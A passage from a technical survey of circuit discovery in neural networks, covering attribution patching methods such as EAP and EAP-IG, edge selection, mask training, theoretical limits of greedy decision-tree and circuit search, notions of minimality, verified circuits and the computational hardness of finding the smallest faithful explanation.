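Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues found that 3 were enough for circuits and chose 5 for safety, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. They suggest that so few steps are enough because the original and corrupted prompts are similar. Averaging the gradients at just those two prompts worked about as well on five of their six tasks. In their work on feature circuits, Marks and colleagues blend activations inside the network instead of inputs. This has to be done layer by layer, so it takes more compute in deeper networks.

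EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss, whereas EAP cannot. EAP takes the gradient on the original prompt with nothing patched, where the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value. The gradient there is also 0, so every edge would get a score of 0. EAP-IG uses gradients from blended inputs, where they are generally not 0.

Blending the input changes every activation in the network together, unlike patching a single edge. This may be why EAP-IG estimates individual effects only slightly more accurately than EAP, as Hanna and colleagues found. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patching, higher than EAP's on every task, but EAP better reproduced the full ranking of edges. Most edges in that ranking hardly matter. EAP-IG agreed more closely with real patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which have the most influence on whether a small circuit works.

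### Selecting edges from their scores

EAP and EAP-IG assign scores to edges, and a separate step uses those scores to choose a circuit. Syed and colleagues keep the n edges with the highest absolute scores, whether or not those edges connect to each other. An edge contributes nothing if no path runs from it to the output, or if the node it comes from receives only corrupted input, so researchers remove such edges before testing the circuit.

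Hanna and colleagues instead grow the circuit backward from the output, the logits. At each step, their algorithm adds the unused edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, along with the node the edge comes from if that node is new. It stops after adding n edges. Like ACDC, it never revises a choice, but it adds edges rather than deleting them, and it uses fixed scores rather than measuring the network again after each step.

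Consider a made-up graph with two routes from input to output and these absolute scores:

- input→A 0.60, A→C 0.20, C→output 0.90
- input→B 0.50, B→output 0.10

When n is 3, the top three edges are C→output, input→A and input→B. They form no path from input to output, so pruning removes them all. The greedy algorithm starts with C→output, then adds A→C, which ranks fourth overall but scores higher than B→output, and finally adds input→A. These three edges form a complete path from input to output.

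When n is 2, however, the greedy algorithm stops after adding C→output and A→C. These edges don't reach the input, so pruning removes both. The algorithm chose the route with the strongest last edge without checking whether the whole route fit within two edges, as the route through B would have. Growing the circuit forwards from the input would prevent nodes without inputs, but could leave nodes with no path to the output.

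Hanna and colleagues found that greedy selection gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges, but it can't make up for inaccurate edge scores. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, and faithful circuits for this task need that edge. With n at 100 or 200, pruning removed every edge in the EAP circuits with either selection method.

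*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) replaces greedy selection with an integer linear program. Each edge has a variable that is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if not, and a solver finds the set of edges with the highest total score under a limit on their number. The circuit must include the input and the output, and every other node in it must have at least one edge in and one edge out. In the example with n at 2, the solver would choose the route through B.

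The solver's selection is optimal for the given scores, but not necessarily for the network. Nikankin and colleagues found that its circuits had much higher total scores than greedy ones but were little more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores are the weak point. Adding up scores assumes that edges act independently, so the solver can't correct for redundancy between them. The solver also becomes slow on large graphs, which limited the models and tasks they could test.

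### Signed and absolute scores

When L is a loss, a positive score means that patching the edge would make performance worse, so the edge helps the network do the task. A negative score means that patching the edge would improve performance. Choosing the edges with the highest signed scores produces a circuit that performs well but leaves out components that hurt performance, such as the IOI heads that lower the correct name's logit. Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores so that the circuit can include both kinds of edge.

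According to Nikankin and colleagues, the MIB benchmark uses signed scores to find parts that improve performance and absolute scores to find a circuit that matches the network. But they found that selecting edges by absolute score can include too many negative edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. They therefore reserve a share of the circuit for positive edges. If the circuit has room for 100 edges and the share is 0.6, they first add the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 remaining edges with the highest absolute scores. The best share varies by model and task, so it has to be tuned each time.

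The sign of an edge's score can also change with the choice of prompts. When Nikankin and colleagues calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples of IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. They then resampled the prompts many times and kept only the edges whose scores stayed clearly on one side of zero. This helped most when the aim was performance, but it often made the circuits worse when the aim was to match the network.

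ACDC requires a similar choice of metric. If it uses the logit difference, it deletes the heads that work against the right answer, because removing them increases that difference. It should keep them with KL divergence, since removing them changes the network's predictions, but Conmy and colleagues recovered these heads only with very small thresholds.

### Training a mask or a policy

Other methods attach a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, to each edge or node, and use gradient descent to adjust all the masks at once while leaving the network's weights unchanged. A mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the original activation and 30% of the corrupted one. The training loss penalizes both mismatch with the full network and keeping too many parts. At the end, these methods round each mask to 0 or 1. Unlike ACDC, they can bring back a part during training after almost removing it.

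Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linguistic information in networks, puts masks on nodes such as heads and MLPs. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts them on edges, and minimises

D(G‖H) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The method increases λ₁ and λ₂ while s is below the target, which makes the penalty harder to ignore. It draws the masks from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, so that the final rounding changes less. With edge masks alone, Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to remove enough edges, so they added a second set of masks that can switch off all the edges out of a node at once.

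Training the masks together lets the value of one edge depend on the others, but gradient descent can still settle on a suboptimal circuit. Joint training also uses a lot of memory, because each node needs its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of a shared residual stream. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reduces the work by using EAP to discard low-scoring edges before training masks on the rest. An edge that EAP wrongly discards cannot return, so the cut-off must be loose enough to keep parts that score poorly alone but matter in combination.

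The pruning settings also need careful tuning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains node masks on networks in which most weights are zero, and tunes the settings separately for each model and task, using 32 rounds of eight pruning runs each. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those found by ranking nodes by gradient scores. However, the loss measures how well the circuit does the task rather than how closely it matches the network, so a small circuit with a low loss may not reproduce the network's mistakes.

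Khadka trains a separate neural network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small. At each step the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one node, or stop. After each cut, a single forward pass measures the faithfulness f of the k edges that remain out of K. The reward is the change in

w(1 − k/K) − c × max(0, f* − f)

where f* is the faithfulness target and c is large compared with w. The policy therefore gains by removing edges, but loses heavily if faithfulness falls below the target. Cuts are permanent, as in ACDC, but training takes account of later rewards, so the policy can learn to avoid a cut that looks good now and causes trouble later.

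Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours and then applied it to seven others. Training took roughly 600,000 forward passes, and finding each circuit then took about 2,500. The circuits were larger than ACDC's on nine of the ten behaviours compared. The policy can choose only from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, so Khadka left out induction, which needed a starting set of about 16,000 edges to yield a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small.

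## What has been proved about greedy search

Proofs about greedy search show how far the trees and circuits it finds can fall short of the best ones, and when the gap stays small. In most of the results on trees, the network is a function f from n binary features to one of two answers, every input is equally likely, and a tree's size is its number of leaves.

### Exclusive-or and information gain

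The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network has 20 features and computes x1 XOR x2. It answers 1 on half of all inputs, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. Where x1 = 0, the answer is the value of x2, and where x1 = 1, it is the opposite. Half of the answers are 1 in either case, so both branches of a split on x1 still have an entropy of 1 bit:

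gain(x1) = 1 − ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0

The gain for x3, which the network ignores, is also 0. A greedy builder therefore has no basis for choosing x1 or x2 over the 18 features that do not matter, even though a tree that tests x1 and then x2 has only four leaves and a fidelity of 1.

A builder that requires a positive gain stops at a single leaf, with a fidelity of 0.5. A builder that continues has to choose features arbitrarily until a path includes x1 or x2, after which the other one has a gain of 1 bit and comes next. In the worst case, the tree tests all 18 irrelevant features before either one, and it reaches 262,144 leaves with a fidelity of still only 0.5. If the builder breaks ties at random, the finished tree has about 22,000 leaves on average. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) point out in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that with n features, the tree may grow to a size of order 2ⁿ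 before it does better than guessing.

A different score does not help with XOR. CART and two other widely used algorithms, ID3 and C4.5, all calculate gain from an impurity function G(p), where p is the share of inputs that get the answer 1. G is 0 when p is 0 or 1, peaks at p = ½ and curves downwards on both sides. For XOR, a split on any one feature leaves p at ½ in both branches, so the gain is 0 whichever function the builder uses. TREPAN's m-of-n tests help only by chance. If the search for a test starts from x1, adding x2 gives a gain of 0.311 bits, but x1 scores no higher than any other feature.

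### Size bounds for monotone functions

Real data arguably rarely look like XOR. Many real relationships are monotone, meaning that raising a feature always pushes the answer in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. In a monotone loan model, for example, a higher income never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Fiat and Pechyony conjectured in 2004 that greedy trees for monotone functions are not far from the smallest possible size. In 2009, Lee proposed a weaker version, in which the tree only has to approximate the function and its size may grow as any fixed power of the smallest size.

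Blanc, Lange and Tan disproved both conjectures, though they also proved that greedy trees cannot do arbitrarily badly on monotone functions. Their analysis uses the influence of a feature, which is the probability that flipping it changes the answer:

Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with feature i flipped)]

In the earlier example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), flipping x1 changes the answer whenever x2 or x3 is 1, so its influence is ¾. The influences of x2 and x3 are ¼ each. For a monotone function, influence equals the difference a feature makes to the average answer, which here is ¾ − 0 for x1 and ½ − ¼ for x2. The feature with the most influence therefore also has the highest gain, under any impurity function. This equality fails for XOR, where x1 and x2 each have an influence of 1 but neither makes any difference to the average answer.

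The proof tracks a quantity that Blanc and colleagues call the cost of a tree:

cost = Σ 2^(−depth of ℓ) × Inf(f_ℓ)

The sum runs over the leaves ℓ, f_ℓ is the function on the inputs that reach ℓ, and Inf adds up the influences of all the features there. The cost is never lower than the tree's error. Splitting a leaf lowers the cost by exactly the influence of the tested feature at that leaf, weighted by the share of inputs that reach it. If some tree with s leaves computes f, the cost starts at log s or less. An older theorem guarantees that f also has at least one fairly influential feature. As a result, while the error is above ε, split number j lowers the cost by at least

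ε / ((j + 1) log s)

These reductions shrink like ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so their sum grows very slowly. The argument guarantees only that the tree is finished within a number of splits exponential in (log s)²/ε. A closer analysis gives somewhat better bounds.

Surrogate trees need a more general result, because a small tree can rarely match a network exactly. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020), in *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction*, consider every monotone function, whether or not a small tree computes it. They ask how large the greedy tree must be for its error to come within ε of the error of the best tree with s leaves. In the table below, O and Ω hide constant factors, and a tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors.

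| Functions | Splitting rule | Size that is always enough | Size that is sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any f that a tree with s leaves computes | Highest influence | s^O(log(s/ε) × log(1/ε)) | s^Ω̃(log s) |
| Monotone f that a tree with s leaves computes | Highest gain | s^O(√(log s)/ε) | s^Ω̃((log s)^¼) |
| Any monotone f | Highest gain | s^Õ((log s)/ε²) | s^Ω̃(log s) |

All these bounds allow some error. Blanc and colleagues found a monotone function that a tree with about n leaves can compute, but the greedy tree needs size exponential in n to match it exactly.

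If s = 1,024, then log s is 10 and, ignoring the hidden constants and ε, s^√(log s) is about 3 billion leaves and s^(log s) is about 10³⁰. An upper bound this large is no help to someone who wants a tree with 16 leaves. The lower bound in the middle row is much smaller, at about 225,000 leaves by the same calculation, which is less than s². It refutes Lee's conjecture because it eventually outgrows every fixed power of s, but we learn little from it at practical sizes.

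The lower bound in the last row is more worrying for surrogate trees. For some monotone functions, a tree with s leaves can reach a fidelity of at least 0.99, while a greedy tree needs s^Ω̃(log s) leaves to reach even 0.51. The functions in the proof are artificial, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens.

The positive result in the last row also holds for real-valued features and unequal probabilities, if the features are independent and the comparison is with trees of depth O(log s). TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it fits the independence assumption better than the method of Bastani and colleagues, which uses clusters to preserve relations between features. Monotonicity is harder to guarantee, because a network may not be monotone even if the true relationship in its training data is.

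The influence rule in the first row does not require monotonicity, and it immediately picks x1 or x2 for XOR. It is hard to use in ordinary machine learning because calculating influence requires the function's outputs on flipped inputs, which a fixed data set rarely contains. A surrogate-tree builder can get these outputs by querying the network.

### Perturbing the inputs

The XOR failure depends on each feature being 0 and 1 equally often. If each feature is 1 with probability 0.6 instead, the network outputs 1 on 40% of inputs with x1 = 1 and on 60% of those with x1 = 0. The gain for x1 is then about 0.028 bits, while the gain for an irrelevant feature is still 0. With enough samples, a greedy builder would find x1.

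Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach proved this observation in a smoothed setting, where the features are independent and the probability of each one being 1 is shifted by a small random amount. In this setting, if a function depends on only k features, a greedy tree of depth k matches it perfectly. They conjectured that something similar would hold for any function that a tree of depth k computes. Such a function can depend on far more than k features, because different branches can test different features.

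*Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) refuted the conjecture with a counterexample built on the addressing function. This function takes k address bits and 2^k memory bits, and outputs the memory bit at the given address. For k = 3, the address 101 selects memory bit 5. A good tree tests the three address bits and then the selected memory bit, so its depth is 4.

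Blanc and colleagues mislead the greedy builder by replacing each address bit with the parity of several new features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If five features are each 1 with probability 0.6, changing one of them from 0 to 1 changes the probability that their parity is 1 by only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Changing a memory bit affects the average answer much more, by about 1/8 when k = 3 and the addresses are about equally likely. The builder therefore tests memory bits first, although they are of little use without the address.

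In the formal result, each feature is 1 with a probability between δ and 1 − δ, so δ limits how unbalanced the features may be. A tree of depth O(k/δ) computes the function exactly, but a greedy tree either has a depth of at least 2^k or makes errors on a share of inputs proportional to δ. With k = 10, a greedy tree that avoids this error has a path of at least 1,024 tests. The proof assumes unlimited samples, so noisy estimates do not cause the failure.

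Blanc and colleagues also show that the positive theorem's guarantee can fail after a small change to the function. They construct functions that match a function of about k features on all but a share ε of inputs, but a greedy tree must reach depth ε × 2^Ω(k) before it is accurate on them. The theorem therefore does not cover a network that has learned a simple rule with a few exceptions.

### Splitting rules that consider several features together

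A builder can avoid the XOR failure by scoring features in groups. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) propose such a rule in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*. They write features and answers as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and give feature i the score

score(i) = Σ (1 − δ)^|S| × (average of f(x) × the product of the features in S)²

The sum runs over every set S that contains i and has at most d features. The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, gives larger sets less weight. For XOR, the product x1·x2 determines the answer, so the set {x1, x2} contributes (1 − δ)² to the scores of x1 and x2, and every other feature scores 0.

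Their guarantee holds for every function, not only monotone ones. The tree has at most s^Õ((log s)²/ε²) leaves, and its error is at most a constant multiple of the best s-leaf tree's error, plus ε. Building the tree requires only random labelled examples, not queries on chosen inputs. The theorem assumes binary features and equally likely inputs.

However, the rule can require a lot of computation. The theorem sets δ to ε/log s and d to log(1/ε)/δ. For s = 16 and ε = 0.1, d is around 100, so for a network with 20 features, the rule would have to sum over every possible set of features. Limiting d to 2 makes the computation manageable, since 100 features form only 4,950 pairs, but the rule then fails on the parity of three features because no pair of them gives any information about the answer.

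Zhang and Gionis (2022) change the greedy score to reduce the number of tests per input. In *Regularized impurity reduction*, they add terms that favour balanced splits and cheap tests, and prove that the expected number of tests is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum for any distribution over a finite set of inputs. On speed-dating data, their version of C4.5 needed an average of 4.9 tests per person instead of 5.9, and was slightly more accurate. The theorem bounds the average number of tests a reader has to follow, but does not guarantee fidelity on inputs outside the set.

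### OR gates

Greedy trees fail on XOR because no single feature has a visible effect on its own. Greedy circuit search has a similar difficulty with redundant parts, because removing any one of them may have no visible effect. The simplest case is an OR gate, in which two heads feed a later part and either one is enough to activate it.

A ReLU unit can implement such a gate. If x and y are 0 or 1, the expression

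1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

equals 1 unless both are 0. Suppose both heads output 1. Patching either head alone with 0 leaves the output at 1, while patching both lowers it to 0. As in the earlier ACDC example, greedy deletion therefore removes the head it tests first and keeps the other, which gives a perfectly faithful but incomplete circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on a one-layer transformer with exactly this gate, using a single prompt and zero patching. ACDC kept one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing also kept one, along with several unnecessary nodes. A gradient-based method that ranks heads by importance kept neither, because both gradients are 0 when both heads are on. Conmy and colleagues say the toy case has many easy fixes, but it is less clear which improvements would matter most in real language models.

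### Patching in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* compares OR gates with AND gates, which need both inputs, and with ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. Its toy model has two heads that feed a ReLU-based unit. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The unit then gives the following outputs:

| Gate | Both heads on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
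|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The usual way of patching, which the paper calls noising, starts with both heads on and switches one off. This changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not that of the OR gate. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, with both heads off, and restores one. This changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not that of the AND gate. A greedy search with denoising therefore recovers both heads of an OR gate but only one head of an AND gate.

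The paper proposes combining noising and denoising. For ACDC, it adds the change in KL divergence from patching an edge in the normal run to the change from restoring that edge in the corrupted run, then compares the sum with the threshold. For EAP, it adds the two gradient scores, and for Edge Pruning, it averages two separately trained sets of masks. Comparing the noising and denoising circuits also suggests what type of gate an edge belongs to. Edges found only by noising are classed as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges.

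This classification works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, it misses many ADDER edges, which then look like AND edges. The three types also don't cover every case, such as a part that computes the XOR of two heads. Switching off either head when both are on would change the part's output, and so would restoring either head when both are off. The method would therefore label both edges ADDER, although the heads' effects do not add.

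The paper tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, subject agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. It compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the network's performance more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined circuits missed less of the mechanism. The difference was largest for EAP. Results also varied less with the random seed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and 90 fewer with Edge Pruning.

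On IOI, the gates matched the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles, and OR gates mostly combined heads with the same role, as one would expect if those heads back each other up.

Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and the paper acknowledges that this makes a practical advantage difficult to demonstrate. Finding the second input to an OR gate does not raise the faithfulness score, so a method that finds both inputs may score no higher than one that finds only the first. The completeness check in these experiments patches the circuit itself. Patching one input to an AND gate is enough to disable the gate, so a circuit could pass this check with half of its AND edges missing.

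### Four strengths of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest faithful circuit, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four strengths of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a toy network with two binary inputs and six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output is always x2. A circuit consists of some of the nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 on every input.

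| Strength | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v1} |

The locally minimal circuit {v1, v2, v3} shows how testing single removals can miss a smaller faithful circuit. Nodes v2 and v3 cancel each other, so removing only one of them makes the circuit unfaithful. Removing both leaves v1, which is faithful by itself. The circuit {v2, v4} contains no smaller faithful circuit, since neither node is faithful alone, but it is still twice as large as {v1}.

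The table's quasi-minimal example is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because v1 is essential and v6 is not. Greedy deletion on the full network removes only v6, whatever order it uses, so it returns five nodes when one would be enough.

Stronger forms of minimality take more tests to establish. Hadad and colleagues show that binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. A single greedy pass tests each part once. To guarantee local minimality, the search must repeat the pass until a pass removes nothing, because removing a later part can make an earlier part removable. The number of tests can then grow with the square of the network's size. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the three procedures would need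 on the order of 15, 32,000 and a billion tests.

### When greedy deletion reaches a subset-minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This guarantee is much stronger than the one that holds without monotonicity.

Suppose the pass ends with a circuit C that contains a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let i be a part of C that is not in C′. When the search tested i, the circuit still contained all of C, so without i it still contained all of C′. By monotonicity, the circuit without i was faithful, so the search would have deleted i. But i is in C, so no such C′ exists.

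The six-node network is not monotonic, because {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} is not. Ordinary faithfulness scores can also be non-monotonic. In the invented ACDC run described earlier, deleting the edge input→C reduced the KL divergence from 0.10 to 0.09, so with a limit of 0.095, the smaller circuit would count as faithful and the larger one would not. Heads that suppress the right answer can have the same effect, since adding such a head may move the circuit's output further from the network's until the heads it counteracts are also included. ACDC does not quite fit the theorem, because it limits the rise in KL divergence at each step instead of testing the whole circuit against a fixed standard.

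Faithfulness can be made monotonic by defining it more strictly. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to stay close to the network for every input in a region, and for every set of values that the patched parts could take for inputs in a region at least as large. Returning a part to the circuit then gives it a value that the test has already covered. The proof also requires any mixture of activations from different inputs to be one that a single input could produce. This is hard to satisfy, because the parts of a network receive the same input and their activations tend to vary together.

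Even a subset-minimal circuit can be incomplete. Suppose two heads form an OR gate, so that either head is faithful alone and so are both together. This satisfies monotonicity, and greedy deletion returns one head. That circuit is subset-minimal, and no faithful circuit is smaller, but it leaves out the backup head because this definition of faithfulness treats a backup as unnecessary.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to check how close a greedy circuit comes to the smallest size. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In an AND gate, each head is a blocking set by itself, whereas in an OR gate the only minimal blocking set is the pair of heads. The smallest selection that includes a part from every blocking set is therefore the smallest faithful circuit. Finding that selection is NP-complete, although solvers can often do it. Hadad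 and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit met this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would have been faithful.

### Certified circuits

Neural network verification can prove that a circuit is faithful for every input in a region, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of a bad output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output.

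To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of it to the full network so that both receive the same input. They use the verifier to determine whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The certified version of greedy deletion removes a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

They compared this with greedy deletion that checks only sampled inputs, and used zero patching in both cases. The image networks classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or processed runway images (TaxiNet). The parts were single neurons in the MNIST network. In the other networks, they were convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. Each region consisted of all inputs within a small distance of given images.

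| Data set | Sampled: parts | Sampled: faithful over the whole region | Sampled: time | Certified: parts | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits were faithful over the whole region, as the search guarantees, so the comparison is mainly informative about the sampled circuits. Most of those failed on some input close to the images used to find them. One bad input anywhere in the region counts as a failure, so a circuit that fails may still match the network on almost every nearby image. The certified circuits were 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones and took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find.

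A second experiment kept the inputs fixed and varied the values of the patched parts. Circuits found with zero patching stayed faithful over the whole range of values in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with mean patching in 33% to 63%. Certified circuits again stayed faithful in 100% of cases and were similar in size. The choice of patching method therefore affects both which circuit a search accepts and how that circuit scores.

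These results cover only small image networks because verification scales poorly. The verifier has to bound the output of every nonlinear unit across the whole region, and those bounds become looser or take more computation as a network gets deeper. Greedy deletion also needs a separate proof for each part it tests. At one minute per proof, testing every edge of GPT-2 small would take more than three weeks, and each proof about a network of that size would take longer than a minute. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

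Text also has no obvious equivalent of a region of nearby images. An image is still valid after a pixel changes slightly, but the smallest change to a sentence replaces a whole token, so a certificate for the area immediately around one sentence's embeddings might cover no other sentence.

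## How hard it is to find the smallest faithful explanation

Greedy search can miss the smallest faithful tree or circuit, and for most versions of the problem, no other fast algorithm can always find it either, unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The difficulty comes from requiring the explanation to be small, since the whole network is already a perfectly faithful circuit of itself.

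### Four kinds of hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can at least check a proposed solution. One example is the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices that all have edges to one another. Finding such a group may take a long time, but checking k given vertices is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly.

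A related class, coNP, contains problems for which a fast program can check a counterexample. Deciding whether a circuit agrees with the network on every input is in coNP, because a single input on which they differ is a counterexample, and a program can check it by running both.

Problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, combine a choice with a check of this kind. An example is deciding whether some circuit of at most 20 neurons agrees with the network on every input. Even after someone proposes a circuit, a disagreement could be hidden among exponentially many inputs. A problem that is complete for this level cannot be translated quickly into an NP problem, so a single call to an NP solver is not enough to solve it.

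Fixed-parameter tractability concerns problems in which some quantity k is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) contrasts clique with vertex cover, which asks for k vertices that include at least one end of every edge. An algorithm can solve vertex cover in about 2^k × n steps, where n is the size of the graph, so the problem is manageable even in a huge graph if k is small. Clique is W[1]-hard, so no algorithm of this type can solve it if another standard assumption holds.

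Finally, an inapproximability result means that no fast algorithm can always get within a stated margin of the best answer, for example by finding a tree at most twice the smallest size.

### The smallest decision tree

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that it is NP-hard to find an optimal tree that fits a given data set, for trees whose tests can be more complex than checking one feature. Later proofs covered ordinary trees and learners that receive random labelled examples. But someone extracting a tree from a network can also query the network, and the older proofs don't apply to learners that can make queries. Those proofs rely on the difficulty of finding a secret set of features, where the function outputs 1 if any feature in the set is 1. A learner with queries can find the set by turning on one feature at a time and checking whether the output is 1.

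Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) closed this gap in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, using a function built from a graph, with one feature per vertex. The function outputs 1 when exactly two features are on and an edge joins their vertices. Anyone with the graph can answer queries about this function without knowing the graph's smallest vertex cover, but the size of the smallest tree depends on that cover.

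When every feature is off, the input's path through the tree must test at least one end of every edge. If the path skipped both ends of some edge, the input with only those two features on would reach the same leaf and wrongly get a 0. The features on the path therefore form a vertex cover. Conversely, a small cover helps keep the tree small, because once every vertex in the cover is off, no edge can have both ends on.

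For a graph with n vertices and m edges, a cover of size k gives a tree with at most k + m + mn leaves. If every cover has at least k′ vertices, every tree has at least k′ + m leaves. The term mn is so large that it hides the difference between k and k′, so Koch and colleagues use a padded version of the function, with these bounds:

- with a cover of size k, some tree has at most (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn leaves
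- if every cover has at least k′ vertices, every tree has at least (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m) leaves

Suppose n = 200, m = 300, k = 100 and k′ = 110. Without padding (ℓ = 0), the smallest tree has at most 60,400 nodes for one kind of graph and at least 410 for the other, so the two ranges overlap. With ℓ + 1 = 10,000, the limits become 4,060,000 and 4,100,000, so we can tell from the size of the smallest tree which kind of graph it came from. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard in general, so finding the smallest tree is also NP-hard.

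The theorem also covers trees that only approximate the network, which is all a surrogate tree has to do. Koch and colleagues construct a distribution of inputs on which every tree that is too small has an error rate above some constant. The result holds even when the learner has a complete description of the function, so access to a network's weights does not by itself remove the difficulty. The fastest known algorithm for the exact problem takes a number of steps exponential in the number of features, which is about a million steps for 20 features and 10³⁰ for 100, ignoring constants.

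The difficulty depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. If all inputs are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan uses queries to find a tree of the smallest size s in poly(n) · s^O(log log s) time, which is almost polynomial. Surrogate trees usually have to match a network on realistic data, where this guarantee does not apply.

Most readers would accept a tree slightly larger than the smallest, but Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if the tree may be C times the smallest size, for any constant C. They first prove this for a factor slightly above 1, then amplify the factor by taking the exclusive-or of r separate copies of the function. A tree for the combined function has to compute every copy, so sizes multiply and the factor is raised to the power r.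 With 70 copies, a factor of 1.01 becomes about 2. The theorem holds only for error rates below a limit that shrinks as C grows, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that finds small trees with somewhat lower fidelity.

In the other direction, the best guarantee for growing a tree quickly dates from 1989. With n features and a smallest tree of s leaves, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes n^O(log s) steps, but its tree can also have n^O(log s) leaves. If n is 20 and s is 16, that is about 160,000 leaves, ignoring constants.

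### Questions about circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many of the questions researchers ask about circuits. It studies multilayer perceptrons, treats each neuron as a part, and usually requires the circuit to give exactly the same binary answer as the network. A "sufficient" circuit reproduces the network's answer when the rest of the network is removed, so it is faithful under zero patching. Local questions concern one or finitely many known inputs, while global questions concern every possible input.

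| Question | Local | Global | Fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Ruled out |
| Minimal sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard | Unknown |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Fast | Unknown | Not needed for local version |
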